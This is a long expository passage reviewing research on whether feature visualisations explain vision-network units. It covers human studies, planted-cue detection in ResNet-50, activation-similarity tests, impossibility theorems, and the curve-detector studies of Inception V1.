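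Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks without using human participants. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. When the researchers trained a network from scratch, its score peaked after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suspect that training first produces simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. These comparisons used photographs as references, so they provide little evidence about synthetic images.

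### Getting the right answer by elimination

Another weakness of the task with two photographs is that people can score above chance even when the references contain little or no information about what excites the unit. As a control, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Chance was 50 percent, but people scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32.

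They could do this because they still had the weakly exciting references. If those all show corn and one of the two test photographs does too, the other is probably the right answer, so a participant can choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects.

Elimination also distorts comparisons between networks. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent, but ViT-B/32 gained more over its own baseline, about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

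Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. To explain the feature, the study showed everyone a MACO image, nine photographs that excite the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph. The features were directions in the last layer of six networks, and the analysis included 377 people.

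Clicks were scored from 0 to 100, with 50 for a spot of average activation. People scored highest, at 86, on features from an ordinary classifier trained on labelled photographs, and lowest, at 71, on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels. But they were most confident about DINOv2, with an average self-rating of 3.68 out of 5 against 3.61 for the ordinary classifier, so confidence is a poor guide to whether people have understood a feature.

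Features that respond to a small, well-defined area were easier to locate. Across the six networks, the correlation between how concentrated the responses were and how well people clicked was 0.91. The scoring doesn't seem to explain this, because it makes high scores harder to get on these features. A random click would average 50 only if half of the pixels were below the average activation. If 80 percent were below it, as happens when the response is concentrated in one spot, a random click would average 35.

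The right answers in the clicking task come from a saliency method, RISE, which could itself be wrong. Scoring the clicks with another saliency method gave broadly the same ranking of the networks, but both methods could be wrong in the same way. Since participants saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, the experiment also doesn't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

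### Planted cues

In all these experiments, the researchers knew how strongly a unit responded but not why. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting the cause themselves. They trained ResNet-50 to give a particular wrong label whenever a particular cue appeared, a kind of planted fault that security researchers call a trojan. They then tested whether pictures of the network could help people find the cue.

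There were 12 cues, four of each kind:

- A small image pasted into the photograph. A smiley face, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- A change of style over the whole photograph, such as a texture of jellybeans or elephant skin.
- An ordinary object that happened to be in the scene. A fork made the network more likely to answer "cicada".

The researchers used nine methods to synthesise or assemble images meant to reveal the cues. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per cue and chose the cue from eight options, so someone guessing at random would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods.

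The best single method led people to the right cue 49 percent of the time. Nothing worked for the changes of style. Combining all nine methods gave the highest average, but not by a significant margin.

Ordinary feature visualisation had mixed results. Images that maximised the score for the wrong label were among the most helpful when a small network generated the pixels, but among the least helpful when the program built them from waves, as in the 2017 recipe. Both methods used the same unit and goal, so the difference came from how the program represented the image. Visualising ten internal neurons that contributed strongly to the label was less useful than visualising the label itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a cue through a pattern across many neurons, and that each neuron also responds to irrelevant things.

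A feature visualisation may also miss a planted cue, such as a smiley face that raises the "bullfrog" score, because frogs raise that score too and the optimised image may fill with them. The other leading methods searched for a patch that changes the network's classification when pasted into a photograph of something else. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, and some versions penalise patches that look like the labelled object.

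Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, using only the pasted cues. These methods had a big advantage because they started from photographs that already contained the cue and only had to highlight it. They measured the correlation between each map and the position of the cue. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector modestly on average.

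This is a poor result for saliency maps, but it can't be compared directly with the 49 percent for synthetic images, because nobody looked at the maps and tried to name the cue. A map that highlighted just the smiley's mouth would have a low correlation with the whole patch but might still be enough for a developer to name the cue.

Planted cues are probably easier to find than real faults, since this kind of training tends to link the cue strongly to the label. But 12 cues and a multiple-choice test are a narrow basis for dismissing a method, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

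### Experts with several tools

Most participants in these experiments had to answer from a fixed set of pictures. A researcher investigating a unit would normally look at synthetic images, photographs and activations together, form a guess and then test it. The experts could not run any tests, which may be the main reason they did no better than lay people.

Showing people more kinds of picture doesn't seem to be enough. Mixing photographs with synthetic images gave no advantage in the task with covered photographs, and combining nine methods gave at most a small advantage for planted cues.

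In a competition on the same network, experts could use any method they liked. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that five teams tried to identify four secret cues, all everyday objects. A spoon made the network label an image "lawn mower", and a carrot made it label an image "drum". All five teams found the spoon, and two found all four cues.

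One of the two successful teams trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. The team also set a new record for helping crowdworkers find the original cues, though changes of style remained hard to find. The other team's method, *TextCAVs* (2024), is a version of TCAV that works from typed concepts and produces no pictures, so an expert can test ideas quickly. Another team, which used a form of feature visualisation with a very weak regulariser, found three of the four planted cues. It reported that maximising the label's score tended to hide planted cues behind the label's normal features, and it changed its method to reduce this effect.

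These results suggest that experts can do much better when they can test their guesses, but the competition made the search easier than it would be in practice. The teams knew that each cue existed and which label it produced. Both successful methods could also use a clean version of the network for comparison, which a developer who suspects a fault in a new network may not have.

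## Does the network treat feature visualisations as it treats photographs?

People may learn less from synthetic images than from photographs partly because the network processes the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), the network that Olah and colleagues used in their 2017 guide to feature visualisation. In most layers, the network processed photographs of a class about as similarly to that class's synthetic image as to photographs of unrelated things. The paper also proves that even a feature visualisation that shows a unit's true maximum guarantees almost nothing about how the unit responds to other images.

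### Comparing activations layer by layer

The test uses units in the network's final layer. Each unit stands for a label, such as "airplane", so it is clear which photographs should activate it. Different photographs of airplanes tend to activate some of the same units in earlier layers, perhaps including one that responds to wings. If the synthetic image for "airplane" shows what the network responds to in photographs, it should activate many of those units too.

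Geirhos and colleagues measured how similarly two images activated each layer, using rank correlation. If a layer has $n$ activations, and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of activation $i$ in the two images, the rank correlation (when there are no ties) is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a layer has five activations. A photograph produces 9, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a synthetic image produces 40, 2, 30, 1 and 0. Only the second and third activations swap ranks, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The synthetic image's activations go much higher, as they usually do, but this doesn't affect the correlation because it depends only on ranks. Two other similarity measures, including cosine similarity, led to the same conclusion.

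The researchers then put the correlations on a common scale. Write $r_{\text{same}}$ for the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{syn}}$ for a synthetic image and photographs of its class. The score for a layer is

$$\frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs of different classes resemble one another. It stayed near 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because a program optimised the image to produce a high output for its label at the end of the network.

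The researchers used only ten randomly chosen classes out of 1,000, with ten synthetic images for each. Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken around 1,800 years of computing, so they sampled the pairs. They also averaged the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so the point where it starts to rise is approximate.

### How much the early layers matter

A mismatch in the early layers can be acceptable. A line drawing of an airplane shares few colours or textures with a photograph, but it still shows the wings. Geirhos and colleagues accept a mismatch in low-level features, but object that it continues into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts. If the synthetic image excites the "airplane" unit without exciting the wing detectors that photographs excite, it shows one way to excite the unit, but not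 how photographs excite it.

The scale makes small differences hard to judge. Suppose that in some layer, photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.22 and photographs of different classes 0.20. A synthetic image with a correlation of 0.20 then scores 0, although a correlation just 0.02 higher would give it a perfect score. It would also score 0 if the same-class correlation were 0.60. Stretching every Grad-CAM map to the full colour range causes the same problem. The researchers left out the few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, and they printed the unscaled correlations in an appendix. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which compares activations to evaluate saliency methods, warns of the opposite problem in unscaled plots, where the compressed scale in ResNet-50's early layers can obscure differences between methods.

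Layout may also account for part of the mismatch. The largest layer in the test has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation treats the same channel at two positions as two separate activations. Synthetic images often repeat one motif across the whole frame, which few photographs do. The baseline already allows for some differences in layout, because photographs of airplanes also vary in layout. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

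A reviewer asked whether synthetic images fail only because they are unlike anything in the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has the same labels as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside those labels. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that a simple change of data could not explain the result.

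This doesn't quite answer the reviewer, because both photographs in each pair came from the new collection. Two photographs of an unfamiliar animal can resemble each other closely without resembling anything in ImageNet. A fairer comparison would pair ImageNet photographs with drawings or paintings of the same objects, which are unusual images that people can still recognise.

The check is good evidence against the standard method on this network. But it covers only units that stand for labels, and many published feature visualisations show units in the middle of a network. For those, a researcher could compare the synthetic image with the photographs that activate the unit most.

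Passing this check would prove much less than failing it, as with the weight randomisation tests for saliency maps. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field. The network would process this image much like a photograph, so the image would pass the check, but the viewer would still think the unit detects cows.

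### Images designed to stay close to photographs

The most direct reply so far is *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the chosen unit. The program maximises the usual $a - \lambda R$, where $R$ is now the distance between the new image's activations in an early layer and the photograph's. The larger $\lambda$ is, the closer the image stays to the photograph.

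The researchers repeated the layer-by-layer comparison with 1,751 photographs from 50 classes. Ordinary feature visualisations again matched the photographs poorly. Surprisingly, accentuated images made with a moderate $\lambda$ correlated more strongly, on average, with photographs of their class than those photographs did with one another, even though the comparison left out the photograph each image started from. The researchers call these accentuated images "super-natural".

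An image can score higher than real photographs if it produces only the activation pattern they share. Suppose the activations for every photograph of a class are the sum of a shared pattern and an unrelated variation of equal strength. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image that produces only the shared pattern has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with each of them. The accentuated images may similarly exaggerate what is typical of a class, as a caricature does. That is useful for showing typical features, but it doesn't make them better evidence than photographs of how the network handles an ordinary example.

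Accentuation can also add things to a photograph. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the image changed so much that a viewer could wrongly conclude the network had found something like a school bus in the original. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends using a saliency map to hide changes to regions that didn't excite the unit, so the result depends on how faithful that map is. In a small test of how well people could predict a unit's responses, they were 58 percent accurate with accentuated images and 56 percent accurate with photographs, with standard errors of about 5 points.

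VITAL, a 2025 method, matches the activations of a synthetic image to those of reference photographs. For each channel, it sorts the activations from the synthetic image and from the photographs, then pairs them in order. If the synthetic image has activations of 5, 1 and 3 and the reference has 2, 9 and 4, VITAL moves the 5 towards 9, the 3 towards 4 and the 1 towards 2. This discourages a motif that fills the whole frame, because such a motif would produce too many high activations, but it doesn't constrain where things appear in the image.

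Görgün and colleagues compared feature visualisations with photographs of five dog breeds, using ResNet-50's activations just before the final layer. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, the photographs formed five clusters. The images made with the older Fourier method all fell in one spot away from the photographs, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the correct clusters. Such maps distort distances, so this is only rough evidence, but it suggests that the Fourier method's problems may extend almost to the end of some networks.

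These methods all use photographs to shape the image, so the results resemble photographs partly by design. *Sparks of Explainability* makes a similar point about realism scores, which inevitably favour methods that search only among natural-looking images. Similar activations also don't show whether the network's output depends on them. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* treats them as evidence that two images put the network in similar internal states, and tests that dependence with a separate intervention. The equivalent test for feature visualisations would be to switch off the wing detectors and see whether the "airplane" score falls by a similar amount for the synthetic image and for photographs.

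### What the two extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues' theorems concern a problem that better images can't solve. Suppose feature visualisation worked perfectly and gave the viewer the two images that excite a unit most and least, with the unit's activation for each. The viewer would still have to predict the unit's activation for any other image.

Suppose an image changes gradually from the least exciting one to the most exciting one, and $x$ is its position along that blend, from 0 to 1. One unit has an activation of $x$ and another has an activation of $x^{10}$. Both start at 0 and end at 1, so if these are also the extremes over all images, the two units have identical feature visualisations with identical activations printed underneath. At $x = 0.8$, the first unit's activation is 0.80 and the second's is 0.11. The first unit's response grows steadily as the pattern appears, while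 the second barely responds until the pattern is almost complete.

A viewer who always guesses halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem rules out any guarantee of doing better, however cleverly the viewer interprets the two images. The proof uses two functions such as

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x)$$

Both functions go from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.5$, $f_1$ is still 0 and $f_2$ is already 1, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Each function has a flat stretch where it ties for an extreme, but a slight slope would remove the ties and change almost nothing else. A small ReLU network can compute either function exactly, so knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network doesn't help.

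A second theorem covers the easier task of saying only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is also impossible for the same two functions, $x$ and $x^{10}$, because the correct answers differ everywhere between about 0.5 and 0.93.

### From black boxes to straight lines

The viewer can do better with enough prior knowledge of the function. Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much is enough:

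| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict its value, even roughly? | Can they tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
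| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on steepness helps only if it is strict. The slope of $x^{10}$ reaches 10 at the end of the interval, so a limit of 5 would rule it out, but a limit of 2 still allows both $f_1$ and $f_2$. With a limit of 1, the only function that can rise from 0 to 1 is a straight line. The viewer could then predict every value, so the "no" in that row has exceptions. Günther and colleagues similarly found that the gradient in a saliency map became informative once they assumed small slopes and curvature.

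A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This excludes $f_2$, but $x$ and $x^{10}$ are both convex. Knowing that a function is convex may help the viewer, since the proof now guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range.

Weighted sums are the most surprising row, because they are so simple. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units compute

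$$0.9A + 0.1(1-B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1A + 0.9(1-B)$$

Both units have their highest activation, 1, when A is white and B is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. Their feature visualisations are therefore the same, although the first unit depends almost entirely on A and the second on B. When both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

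The limits on the pixels cause this problem. Each pixel goes to the end of its range, so the image shows the sign of each weight but not its size. If the program fixes the norm of the whole image instead, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image is proportional to the weights and the two units get different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction reliable in this case. Fixing the norm reveals more about the unit, whereas the regularisers described earlier mostly add something that doesn't come from it.

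### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems show that for almost any function, there is another with the same feature visualisation for which the viewer's method of prediction would fail. They don't show how often training produces such a function. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their examples are simple enough for ordinary training to find, but leave open how likely this is.

The result in the row for trained networks is weaker than it sounds. The proof includes $f_1$ and $f_2$ by using hypothetical training data for which each is the best possible answer, with inputs spread evenly over every possible image, nearly all of which would look like static. The proof can't rule out that a network trained on photographs would produce much more predictable units.

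The experiments with people are compatible with the theorems for the same reason. Borowski and colleagues' participants may have scored well above chance because their assumptions about the units suited those in GoogLeNet. The same assumptions would fail for other possible units with the same pictures, and a viewer has no general way to tell from the pictures which kind of unit they have. Measuring the unit's responses to a random sample of photographs would at least show how often the viewer's predictions are right for similar photographs.

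Geirhos and colleagues found what they call very preliminary evidence that the theory matters for real units. If simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes, units that behave more like straight lines should be easier for people to understand. They tested this on 84 units from an earlier experiment. Starting from photographs that strongly excited each unit, they ran the usual optimisation and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. Units with smaller changes in the early steps were easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But the relationship weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a different measure of straightness showed no relationship.

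A maximum also doesn't show how often a unit is active. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* found an image-generator feature whose visualisation was strongest around a time step when the feature was active less often than at its main peak. Someone who chose the clearest picture would therefore have been looking at a less typical time step.

### Exploration and confirmation

In a poster at the machine learning conference ICML, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. A visualisation full of feathers is a good reason to suspect that a unit responds to feathers. To confirm it, a researcher could collect new photographs with and without feathers, predict which will excite the unit, and then measure its activations.

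The paper also recommends that researchers who propose a new visualisation method run the layer-by-layer check on it, and that anyone who uses feature visualisations combine them with other evidence, such as photographs from the data set. It warns regulators not to rely on feature visualisations to audit a company's network, because someone who controls the network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy hardly changes.

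Some later papers still describe these images in stronger terms. *SALVE* (2025), which presents a method for editing networks, uses activation maximisation with a smoothness penalty and random transformations, and describes the result as "revealing the visual pattern it has learned to detect". The image may well suggest the right pattern, but the image alone isn't enough evidence to say that it reveals what the network detects.

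Tufte's proportionality principle is of little help here, because a feature visualisation could show the exact maximum, with the correct activation printed beneath it, and still mislead people about the unit. His rule about context is more useful. An accurate picture of the maximum, like the accurate figures for Connecticut's traffic deaths, leaves out what readers need to interpret it, in this case the unit's response to ordinary photographs. A researcher could supply much of this context with a histogram of the unit's activations on a random sample of photographs, with the synthetic image's activation marked on the same axis. If the mark is far to the right of every photograph, readers can see that none of the sampled photographs produced such a strong response.

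## Curve detectors: pictures backed by other tests

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) includes a graph of how often a unit responds to ordinary images and how strongly, which is context that most feature visualisations lack. The article covers ten units, which the researchers call neurons, in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of Inception V1. Each responds most to curves at one orientation. The researchers tested these units in so many ways that their work is the best case for using feature visualisation as part of the evidence for a mechanism.

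They also divided the statement that a neuron "detects curves" into four claims:

- **Causality:** the neuron responds to curves themselves and not to something that tends to accompany them.
- **Generality:** it responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.
- **Purity:** it has no important second function.
- **Family:** the ten neurons together cover every orientation.

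Synthetic images mainly support the first claim. Optimising an image for any of these neurons produced curves, even with the diversity term that had revealed fur behind the eyes of unit 143. Like the arms on the dumbbells, these curves are unlikely to come from a smoothness penalty. But the images can't show what activates a neuron only weakly.

### Photographs from the whole range

The researchers recorded neuron 379's activation before the ReLU so that they could see negative values too. The average was about −200, and the neuron was active in only 11 percent of cases. They then displayed randomly chosen pieces of photographs from each part of the activation range.

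| Activation of neuron 379 | What the photographs mostly showed |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in its synthetic image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly turned |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The synthetic image could not have shown what is in the bottom row, because an image of what most excites a neuron leaves out whatever suppresses it.

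Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these pieces by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. His labels matched different levels of activation quite cleanly, but the neuron also responded to many images he had called unrelated. When the researchers visualised what had contributed to those responses, they found subtle curves in many of the images and concluded that the neuron was sometimes better than Cammarata at finding curves.

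They may be right, since he had started seeing afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. But the drawings were feature visualisations of neurons in the previous layer, some of which are simpler curve detectors, so the drawings were quite likely to contain curves. A second person labelling the disputed images blind would have been a better check.

Strong activations are too rare to see on an ordinary frequency graph, much as most of the fireboat was invisible in a proportional heatmap. The researchers therefore also plotted each activation multiplied by its probability, which gives its contribution to the neuron's average output. For example, an activation of 10 in 9 percent of cases contributes 0.9, while an activation of 500 in 0.5 percent of cases contributes 2.5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of neuron 379's output.

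Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45 percent to labelling errors and noisy images. That explanation is plausible, but the share is large, and the graph of frequency seemed to show that most of the images labelled as curves excited the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers discuss this openly. They did not publish a graph of how many curves the neuron finds, because they thought labelling errors would dominate it.

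### Ruling out clocks

Many of the photographs that excite neuron 379 most are of clocks, so someone looking only at those could take it for a clock detector. To check what had caused each response, the researchers traced it back one layer. Before the ReLU, the neuron's activation is roughly

$$b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is an activation in the previous layer, $w_i$ is the weight connecting it to the neuron and $b$ is a constant. The contribution of each earlier activation is $w_i a_i$, so a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 8 contribute 4. This avoids the arguments over paths and reference images that affect integrated gradients. The researchers then optimised an image to excite the contributing neurons together, and the results suggested that the curves in the photographs had caused the responses.

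This method has two weaknesses. The image was based on absolute values, so a feature that suppressed the neuron could look the same as one that excited it. The sum is also approximate, because the connection to a curve detector passes through a small intermediate layer, and multiplying the weights together ignores a ReLU (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*).

### Drawing curves at known angles

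Photographs rarely contain only one clear curve, so the researchers also wrote a program to draw curves. They varied the orientation and radius and recorded each neuron's response. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the claim that the detectors are general. The drawings also contained no clocks or fur that could have caused the response.

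The neurons might still be responding to any shape with an edge at the right angle. To test this, the researchers drew pairs of straight lines meeting at a corner, and then a series of shapes that gradually changed from corners into curves. The strongest response rose as the shapes got rounder. Straight edges excited the neurons somewhat, but only in a narrow band of orientations.

The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Knowing that a neuron responds to curves at a certain angle therefore helps predict its typical response, but the prediction can be badly wrong for a particular image.

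In another test, the researchers rotated photographs that excited one of the neurons. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. This would be hard to explain if the ten neurons detected unrelated things that happened to look like curves in their synthetic images.

### Small multiples and radial plots

Tufte recommends small multiples, which are sets of small charts with the same design and scale, so that any difference between them comes from the data. *Curve Detectors* uses them well in a grid of heatmaps, each with the curve's orientation on one axis and its radius on the other. Readers can compare neurons or shapes without learning a new chart each time. These heatmaps show responses measured at every combination of orientation and radius, unlike a heatmap laid over a photograph.

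Radial tuning plots summarise the same experiment. The angle shows the curve's orientation and the distance from the centre shows the neuron's response, so each neuron's responses form a petal. Side-by-side plots for different layers make it easy to see that curve detectors in two earlier layers also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not.

The petals exaggerate differences for anyone who judges them by area. If one neuron responds twice as strongly as another over the same angles, its petal is twice as long but has four times the area. A 100 percent increase in the data becomes a 300 percent increase in area, a lie factor of 3. The 1979 oil barrel chart that Tufte criticised has the same problem.

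Still, the plots have graphical integrity in the most important respect here, because they show evidence against the researchers' own claim. The petals for mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, although the ten neurons were supposed to cover every orientation. Cammarata and colleagues point out the gaps and suggest that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations, help fill them.

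Good charts of a neuron's responses to drawn curves can also mislead if nobody checks how it responds to photographs. Neuron 406 in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### Reading the weights

None of these tests show how the network computes a curve detector's response. The researchers looked at the weights to find that out, and the weights would be just as informative if they were printed as a table of numbers.

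A curve detector in mixed3b gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights connecting two of these neurons form a 5 by 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position. If the simpler detector has a similar orientation, the large positive weights lie along the curve, with small or negative weights around them. If it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron is therefore excited when several short pieces line up into a longer curve, and suppressed when they bend the other way. The pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next.

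This is much stronger evidence for a mechanism than any picture of what most activates the neuron, because it explains why the neuron responds and lets us predict the effect of changing a weight. It also fits the results for photographs, where curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative activations. Later neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors, as one would expect.

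The diagrams show only some of the connections, though, and *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose purpose is unknown. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) asks what justifies choosing particular connections. Its method removes connections automatically and measures how well the simplified circuit preserves a unit's original responses.

### A hand-written replacement

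The researchers' most convincing test was to write the circuit themselves. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers to produce curve detectors. The circuit combines simple edge filters into lines, lines into early curves, and then lines and early curves into full curves. It has about 50,000 weights but needs far fewer rules, because the neurons in each family are rotated copies of one another.

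*Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the hand-written curve detectors with the originals on the same drawn curves. Both sets responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. If the researchers had misunderstood something essential about combining lines into curves, the hand-written detectors would probably have failed to detect the curves.

The hand-written version responds to shape much as the original does, but it lacks the original's tolerance of different colours and textures. A match on drawn curves also doesn't show that Inception V1 would classify photographs just as well with the replacement in place.

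*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical account of this work, takes the match as a sign that the researchers correctly broke the mechanism into its parts. The match alone shows only that their method is one way to detect curves, because another method could give similar responses. The paper's conclusion is still reasonable because the same arrangement is visible in the original weights.

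*Zoom In* reports curve detectors in other networks too (AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet), though it calls the evidence anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced one curve detector in a vision transformer, which has a very different design and processes images as patches. There too, colour-contrast detectors fed into a line detector, which fed into the curve detector. This is a single case study, but it makes the arrangement look less like an accident of Inception V1.

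### The curve detectors nobody had drawn

*Curve Detectors* (2020) concludes that if every way of looking at a neuron gives the same answer, "it's unlikely we're missing something big". *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found some curve detectors that the earlier paper had missed.

Gorton used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions. Some of these directions closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations between those the neurons covered. Gorton tested the directions with the same kind of drawn curves and radial plots, and chose example photographs from ten equal intervals of activation instead of showing only the strongest.

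The autoencoder also split a double curve neuron into three directions. Two of these responded to one curve each, but the third responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many directions at once. The double response shrank while the two single ones grew. This is encouraging, but Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic comparison.

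The earlier tests weren't wrong about the ten neurons, but they all began with a neuron, so however well they agreed, they could not find a detector spread over several. The gaps in the radial plots were the best clue, and readers could see them only because the researchers had drawn the whole family on one scale. A row of ten synthetic curve images would not have revealed the gaps.

The number of petals may be misleading. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the neurons and the autoencoder's directions are both fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. Their method groups directions into blocks so a single block can describe a quantity that varies. One block responded to curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through a full circle, the block's activations traced a closed loop, which the researchers separated into repeating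 waves. The first three waves accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variation.

The first wave repeats every 360 degrees, so it distinguishes all orientations. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve at 30 degrees and one at 210. Fel and colleagues think this explains why some curve-detecting neurons also respond to curves facing the opposite way.

If they are right, the number of separate petals drawn, whether ten or the larger number that an autoencoder finds, depends on the method of analysis and is therefore design variation in Tufte's sense. But their method assumes that features come in blocks, so finding a block doesn't prove that the network uses orientation as a single quantity. A stronger test would be to move the activations around the loop and check whether the later circle and spiral detectors change as predicted.

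### Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiable claims

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. Researchers easily accept a picture that makes sense to them as an explanation, even if no measurement could have counted against it. Their main examples are saliency maps and the study of single neurons. For instance, experiments had found that removing neurons that respond to only one class did no more damage than removing others, even though such neurons look important. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses and test them with measurements.

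The curve work meets this standard well, though better for some of the four claims than for others. The claim about the family was clear enough to be proved wrong, and for single neurons it was at least partly wrong. The drawn corners could have undermined the claim about curves, and the hand-written circuit could have failed. *Zoom In* describes circuits as falsifiable because anyone who understands one should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In an example from Olah's talk, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks from another circuit caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

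The weakest claim is that the neurons are pure, meaning that they respond only to curves. The researchers did not say in advance how many unrelated images would count against this claim, and they explained many of the exceptions as labelling errors. *Zoom In* is more careful and accepts that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else.

*Curve Detectors* says near its end that it is usually possible to understand the main function of a family of neurons at a glance. Leavitt and Morcos would have most reason to object to this remark. The researchers had guessed correctly about curves, but curves are an unusually easy case because they are simple to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the image. Even so, the work took the team months, though they had expected it to take a week. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with covered photographs, people who had only the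 pictures did barely better than chance on many units.

### The activation atlas

Feature visualisations can also be useful when they lead to a quick experiment. The activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues published in 2019, maps the combinations of activations that occur in a layer of Inception V1. Software collects activations from very many photographs and arranges them on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be close together. It then divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell and draws a feature visualisation of each average.

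The researchers used the atlas to look for surprising associations. One tile linked to "great white shark" resembled the stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the image a great white shark. Tiles with noodles seemed to distinguish a wok from a frying pan, and adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan could change its label to "wok".

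The picture supplied the idea in both cases, but the changed label is the evidence.

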